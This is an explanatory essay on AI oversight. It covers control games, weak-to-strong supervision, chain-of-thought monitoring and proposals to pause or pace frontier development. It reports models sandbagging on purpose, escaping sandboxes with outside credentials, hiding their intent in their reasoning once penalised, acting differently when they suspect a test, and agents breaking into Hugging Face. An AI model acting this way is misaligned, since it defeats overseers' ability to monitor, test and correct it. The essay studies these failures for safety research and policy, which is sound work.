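Debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance. It looks much better than the other figures mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Still, debate has a real advantage because one of the debaters is arguing for the right answer. If both become more persuasive, the honest side gains along with the dishonest one, and better judges can get more out of the exchange. This pattern appeared on three of four question sets. On the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

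The Wargames result shows that trends alone can mislead. The monitors improved while their opponents hardly did, yet the estimate is the lowest of the four, presumably because the escaping side started so far ahead. The trend in Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because stronger models hid faults better mostly by producing altered programs that still worked. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer.

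These percentages are not forecasts of how often oversight would fail in a real company. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, and they were playing roles assigned in their prompts. A model that can describe an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. Chat ratings partly measure whether people like an answer, and a model can write pleasant answers without being good at finding faults. The ratings also miss any abilities that nobody has found. The estimates for nested oversight assume that no model reaches the upper plateau and that errors at one step don't affect the next.

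The study is more useful for identifying what a developer would have to measure. It also shows how demanding the target is if a single failure is permanent, since small risks add up over repeated rounds. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing, the developer will more likely than not have lost control by the end of the seventh.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

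An overseer may not need to judge every answer correctly if the stronger model already has most of the ability and training only has to bring it out. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, using a small model in place of a human overseer. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a larger model on those labels. They used the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where the larger model outperformed the small one.

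They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the larger model gets when researchers train it on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 81% has recovered 70% of the gap. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, with help from a training method that let its answers differ from its teacher's.

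The experiment leaves open whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger models. A student can ignore a teacher's random mistakes because they follow no pattern, but it can learn systematic mistakes as if they were part of the task. Calculating the measure also requires correct answers to establish the ceiling, and an overseer of superhuman work wouldn't have them.

In a newer study, the student model resists its supervisors, which makes the test harder. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes how Ryd and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers on purpose, in up to 90% of cases, when its instructions called for this. A second team then tried to recover the model's real ability in mathematics, science and programming, using only ten examples with verified answers and two weaker models as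 supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the still weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The first team knew the second team's methods and could train the model to withstand them.

| Training by the second team | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94%, but 40% in mathematics with Llama |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none in most cases |
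| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced its supervisor. With only the ten verified examples to learn from, it produced too few correct answers for training to strengthen. Imitation broke the habit first, so the model produced some correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

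This is the most encouraging evidence that weak supervision can work on an uncooperative model. The share of full performance differs from the share of the gap recovered, because it includes performance the teacher could already match. The researchers also knew the model was holding back, because they had made it, and ten verified answers helped a great deal. Developers may have neither advantage in work that nobody can check. They also need the model to keep behaving in real use as it did in training.

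### When models recognise a test

Anthropic tested whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain what a program does. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

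That is strong evidence of better control only if the models behaved as they do in real work. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Models may also suspect they are being tested without saying so. Researchers can look for this by analysing activity inside the network. According to the website remio, Anthropic's system card for an earlier Claude Mythos model reported such unstated suspicion in 29% of test sessions.

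A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of tests in which a model suspects something, and assume the worst, that it behaves perfectly whenever it does. Its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is then

true rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − q)

If q were 29%, a measured rate of 3.1% would mean a true rate of 4.4%, which is still a large improvement. If q were 90%, the true rate would be 31%. Near-constant suspicion can therefore make a test almost worthless, though occasional suspicion does little damage.

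The assumption may also be too pessimistic, because a model might break a rule more readily if it has concluded that nothing real is at stake. Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz finds mixed evidence on how much this changes the model's behaviour.

Developers can compare test results with a model's behavior in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic relied partly on such evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, but conceded that a model might do nothing suspicious for many months because the risk of being caught was too great. Anthropic thought this very unlikely in models up to Claude Opus 4.6 because they were poor at concealment, but that reason becomes weaker as models improve at concealment. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2 as reporting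 stronger concealment than in earlier Claude models on several tests, especially when overseers could not see its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 still performed poorly in absolute terms on new tests of covert action.

### When models stop writing down what they do

Overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI found in 2025 that its models often stated openly that they were about to cheat, and that a second model could flag these passages. This helps a weak overseer, because understanding a stated plan to cheat takes much less skill than finding the cheat in the finished work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several organisations, called the method promising but possibly fragile.

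Monitoring a model's reasoning is a fragile form of oversight because training can change the reasoning without changing the behaviour. If developers penalise a model for writing about a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by continuing to use it without mentioning it, which may not reduce its reward.

In a hypothetical example, a model takes 1,000 shortcuts during training and leaves 10% of them out of its reasoning. After developers penalise it for writing about shortcuts, it takes 750 and leaves out 40%. The total has fallen by a quarter, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts has tripled, from 100 to 300. Developers who counted only the shortcuts it mentions would see a fall of half, from 900 to 450, and might think the penalty had worked better than it did. An overseer who reads the reasoning could have caught 90% of the shortcuts before the penalty, but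 only 60% after it.

OpenAI observed this effect in its 2025 experiments, where most of the misbehaviour continued after it penalised thoughts about cheating, and the model hid its intent. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says that it avoids training directly against its monitors so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. A company can follow that rule and still put pressure on the reasoning by mistake. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists such accidental pressure among the reasons to expect reasoning to become less informative. Developers may also reward shorter reasoning, larger models may need less of it, and new designs may not produce readable reasoning at all.

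Earlier in 2026 there was a good case for optimism about supervision, because the models tested had so little control over their reasoning that they would struggle to disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported tests in which models had to follow instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this only 0.3% of the time in long passages of reasoning. GPT-5.2 broke such a rule, noted its mistake, and then broke it four more times.

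OpenAI's later model Astra is much better at controlling its reasoning and at working without reasoning. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", even though it remains OpenAI's main bet.

Hard tasks still offer some protection, because a model that cannot solve a problem internally has to write down the steps. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but that its performance on hard tasks suffers. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's safety researchers (GDM Alignment, 2026), points out that the need to write down steps shows only that the information must be somewhere in the reasoning, not that people will understand it. Fewer tasks also count as hard as models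 improve.

### Whether AI can help the overseers keep up

Overseers can also improve as models do. A person who cannot review 10,000 lines of code alone can ask a model to find the suspicious ones. If each new generation of models also provides better reviewers, the gains in capability that make oversight harder might also make overseers good enough to keep up. This matters because METR attributed the low risk from the models of July 2026 mainly to their limited capabilities.

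In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before they saw two models debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the evidence for this is very weak (p = 1.0). When weaker models were the judges, debate usually made little difference to their accuracy, though it sometimes raised or lowered it.

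Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was with a judge who heard only from the proposer. The scores below average how well the judge identified right answers and wrong ones:

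| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone, proposer and judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points, not significant |
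| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but no better at telling which solutions were right. Those judges also checked the solutions much less once a critic appeared, and treated its opinion as something to summarise rather than check.

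Where critics did help, they cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Reducing this error is important because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique would work about as well and take less computation. The study tested only five pairings, and it used problems that a computer can check, where developers need this kind of help least.

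The best way to help an overseer may depend on how strong the overseer is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to agree, rather than try to win as in a debate. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by about 3%. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow, but if both models make the same mistake, neither is likely to point it out.

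Whether help of this kind closes the gap depends on rates of improvement, which the games make it possible to write down. Suppose the overseer gains m_G rating points for each point by which its assistant's general ability rises, and the overseen model gains m_H for each point of its own. If the assistant improves by a points and the overseen model by b, the overseer catches up only if

m_G × a > m_H × b

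If m_G were 0.6 and m_H were 0.4 (invented values), a 300-point improvement in the overseen model would gain it 120 points in the game, and the assistant would have to improve by more than 200 points to outweigh that. A developer that trusted only an older assistant, which had improved by 150 points, would fall another 30 points behind in the game, even though each point of ability is worth more to the overseer. In Backdoor Code, where m_H is larger than m_G, the assistant would have to improve faster than the model it helps to oversee to keep up.

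The inequality also assumes that the assistant reports what it finds. An assistant from the same family as the overseen model may have the same blind spots, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing before deployment whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. Developers could do this for other kinds of work by planting faults and counting how many the assisted overseer catches, although they can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about.

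## Whether slowing development would narrow the gap

If control is falling behind capability, slowing capability development could give control time to catch up. Some people use the idea of an overhang to argue against a pause. They say that chips, money and better methods would accumulate during it, so progress may resume with a jump that leaves less time to adapt than steady growth would have.

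### The case for waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the pause proposed by campaigners in 2023 would have made little sense. He says nobody had a good use for the extra time, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Learning about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show much more of what can go wrong, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

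In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that safety research needs time even if AI does most of it. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls rather than how high it is. A year's delay would be well worthwhile if research in that time cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but it would achieve nothing if the risk stayed at 20%.

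Delay also prolongs other dangers that safe, very capable AI might remove. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. By that measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For people alive today, who have about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, the reduction would need to be closer to one percentage point. Carlsmith expects at least the first few years of delay to meet both thresholds, but thinks it would be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

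### OpenAI's argument for an early start

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, would be better than a sudden one. A passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* says that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, because an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", another name for a hardware overhang.

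One reader reasoned that if people stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips might improve so much that it could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Many small groups could then build it, and they would be hard to monitor.

Other readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, companies could still buy many more chips, so the overhang would be large. Another thought that ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination harder. A third noted that Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supposedly dangerous stock of computing power.

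OpenAI was open to some restraint even in 2023. In the same statement, it said that developers might at some point have to limit the growth of computing power used for training and slow down at critical moments. By July 2026, Altman was emphasizing this more. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that the company might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

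### What a two-year pause would store

The size of the jump after a pause depends on what keeps growing during it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. A two-year pause in training would therefore forgo about 25-fold growth, or 16-fold to 36-fold across Epoch AI's range of estimates.

Suppose that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year and nothing else changes. If a company spends as much on its first training run after the two-year pause as on its last one before it, the new run will use about 1.8 times as much computing power (1.35²). That is much less than the usual 25-fold growth, most of which comes from spending more on each run.

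Money can pile up too. Companies might keep buying chips during the pause to serve their customers, then switch many of them to training when it ends. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would be 6.25 times as large after two years. (This figure already includes improvements in the chips.)

Better methods add to the stock because they let developers get the same performance from less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, it would halve three times in two years, so the same performance would need only an eighth of the computing power. Without a pause, the 25-fold growth in computing power and the 8-fold gain from better methods would together have produced a 200-fold increase.

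| What grows during the pause | Jump when it ends | Normal progress this equals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of chips | 1.8 times | 3 months |
| Total stock of chips | 6.25 times | 8 months |
| Quality of chips, and methods | 15 times | 12 months |
| Total stock of chips, and methods | 50 times | 18 months |
| No pause, for comparison | 200 times, spread over two years | 24 months |

On these figures, the pause would delay development by at least six months. But the jump in capability when it ended could be anywhere from trivial to alarming, and a pause that stopped only training would put it near the alarming end.

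Several of the assumptions may not hold. Investors might buy far fewer chips if they could not expect better models. Carlsmith thinks methods would probably improve more slowly too, since companies would do less research and have less computing power for experiments, although AI that automates the research could counteract this.

An objection from the opposite side is that the computing power used in the largest training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever, because companies will eventually have no more chips to shift to those runs. If its growth would have slowed to 2.5-fold a year anyway, a two-year pause during which companies kept buying chips and improving methods would only postpone progress. When the pause ended, companies would make two years of progress at once and return to the path they would have followed without it.

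That jump would happen only if somebody lifted the restriction all at once. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that ends suddenly, and would prefer a series of checks that developers must pass before continuing. A government could also raise a limit on training gradually, so that companies use up the stock over several years. While the limit was in force, it would have to fall as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months, the limit would have to drop to an eighth of its original level within two years to keep performance constant.

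Whether the gap would narrow also depends on what happens to control, so none of this shows that it would. Suppose that capability and control could be measured on a common scale, which does not yet exist, and that capability normally gains 10 points a year and control gains 6. Over two years without a pause, the gap widens by 8 points. With a pause, control gains 12 points, and then the 18 months of stored progress add 15 points of capability, so the gap widens by only 3 points.

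Now suppose that control gains just 3 points a year during the pause, because safety researchers have no new models to study. The gap then ends up 9 points wider, slightly worse than with no pause, since a pause helps only if capability loses more progress than control does. OpenAI's 2023 statement gives some reason to worry that a pause would slow safety work, since it said the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

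### Trading time now for time later

Safety researchers have debated the same trade in reverse, asking whether faster progress now might do some good by using up overhangs early. In one online exchange, a researcher offered a rough calculation. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous systems only half a year closer, because investment, chips and products take time to grow whatever happens. Safety work would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If later years were worth twice as much for safety, the two would cancel out:

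0.5 years × 2 = 1 year

More generally, let f be the fraction of the lost time that is later recovered, and v the value of a later year compared with a year now. Speeding up breaks even when f × v = 1. The researcher thought that faster progress had probably been harmful since about the time of GPT-3, but argued that it did less harm than people assumed.

Critics disputed the assumption behind f, the fraction of the time lost now that is regained later. Using up an overhang early regains time only if someone would have used it up later anyway, and if doing so early doesn't attract extra money and ideas. Impressive products do attract money. In the extreme case, where an overhang is the only thing still delaying dangerous AI, using it up regains no time at all. If f is a quarter instead of a half, a later year has to be worth four times as much as a year now, rather than twice as much, to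 justify using up the overhang.

The case for a high v is that researchers can do more useful work once they can study the systems that matter, and that governments and companies take a risk more seriously as it gets closer. But late years could be less valuable than they seem if AI speeds up its own development, because the last year before some critical level might then contain several generations of models, with little time to examine any of them.

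In 2023 the calculation favoured saving time for later, when there would be better models to study, but Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that this later time has come. Anyone who accepted the argument in 2023 for that reason has grounds to want a slowdown in 2026, since a year now may be as useful as a year later. If so, a pause that gains a year now and loses half a year later would be a net gain.

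### Rivals and concentrated power

A company that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway has little reason to wait. Carlsmith argues that this can change if the rivals might wait too. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush as well. But if both go slowly and the eventual risk is 10%, a country that rushes anyway adds 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction. Each side then wants to wait as long as it believes the other will. Waiting no longer works this way if one side does not believe in the danger.

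Governments could check on each other to some extent, because very few companies control crucial points in the supply chain for advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Research on methods is much easier to conceal. If methods improve at the estimated rate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith therefore considers a pause of a few years feasible, but doubts that one lasting decades would hold.

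Trying to close that loophole could concentrate power, which is Carlsmith's main worry. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself. An international scheme might also merge AI development into a single project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military strength to enforce the rules. Either arrangement could give dangerous power to whoever was in charge. Regulation within one country poses less of a problem because the regulator does not have to own the technology, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft but does not build them.

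Carlsmith also warns that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that a US slowdown would reduce the American lead less than people tend to assume. It puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American companies, or 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow those companies so closely. If the American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the lead might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

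Holding back releases keeps a power overhang out of the public's reach, but it does not slow the growth of capability, and the overhang keeps growing inside the company.

### What people proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan also support preparing such tools. They argue that the companies may be wrong about how soon AI will automate its own development, so the government should begin with measures that would do little harm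 if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

The letter would not delay gains in capability or make any model easier to direct. If the effort succeeded, it would give governments a means of interrupting development that they now lack, which would increase control in the wider sense that includes control by governments.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. After developing a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

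The assessments, tests and evaluators are meant to improve control directly, by helping people better understand what a model does and whether its safeguards work. But companies may find it easy to comply only on paper. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these measures but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He also notes that the companies have not given their evaluators quite the access they promised.

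The waiting period would mainly delay gains in capability. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater abilities.

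The ban covers only work on capabilities, so companies could still use the wait to improve control, by testing the new model or using it for safety research. With two or three months instead of 24 hours, the reviewers of Claude Mythos Preview would have had a much better chance of seeing its most worrying behaviour, but only if they had watched the model doing realistic work.

Anthropic has begun with an experimental wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The company also put off pre-training its next model by six weeks, which on Lifland's model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick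 fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland, too, wants much more, starting with a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Thresholds that decide when to stop

Under a capability-threshold policy, a company that finds a model has reached a set level of ability must have particular safeguards in place before it continues. The delay lasts as long as the safeguards take, whether that is two weeks or two years, while the length of a pause with a fixed end date doesn't depend on progress in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed a shared version in November, in which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

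However, somebody has to judge when a model has reached the threshold, which may happen without anyone noticing, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland expects constant disputes over these judgments because the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit is easier to check, but it delays capability gains whether or not control improves.

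A company can also weaken its own thresholds. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its policy in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This makes the policy least reliable in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip precautions.

A delay can fail to show whether a model is safe, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. When the company found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that the model recognised about half of the tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The pause may have improved security, but the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company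 released it anyway.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same regardless of the developer's size. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

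Sacks had already argued in a September post that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission because they were the frontier. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he added that they had commercial reasons to do so, since customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge claims.

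This is a fair challenge to companies that describe their own products as dangerous, and Anthropic's 14-day wait goes only a small way toward answering it. But if only two companies were at the frontier, each would still have to trust the other to wait, and a rival a few months behind could overtake both during a long delay. Amodei replies in the November essay that only a law can make every company comply. VandeHei and Allen found that no such law existed 11 weeks after his first essay.

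The charge also concerns who would pay for the rules, which is separate from whether they would work. Lawmakers could answer much of the objection about costs by exempting small developers, but the rules would then not cover the small models that anyone can download and alter, which safety advocates have long considered a separate risk.
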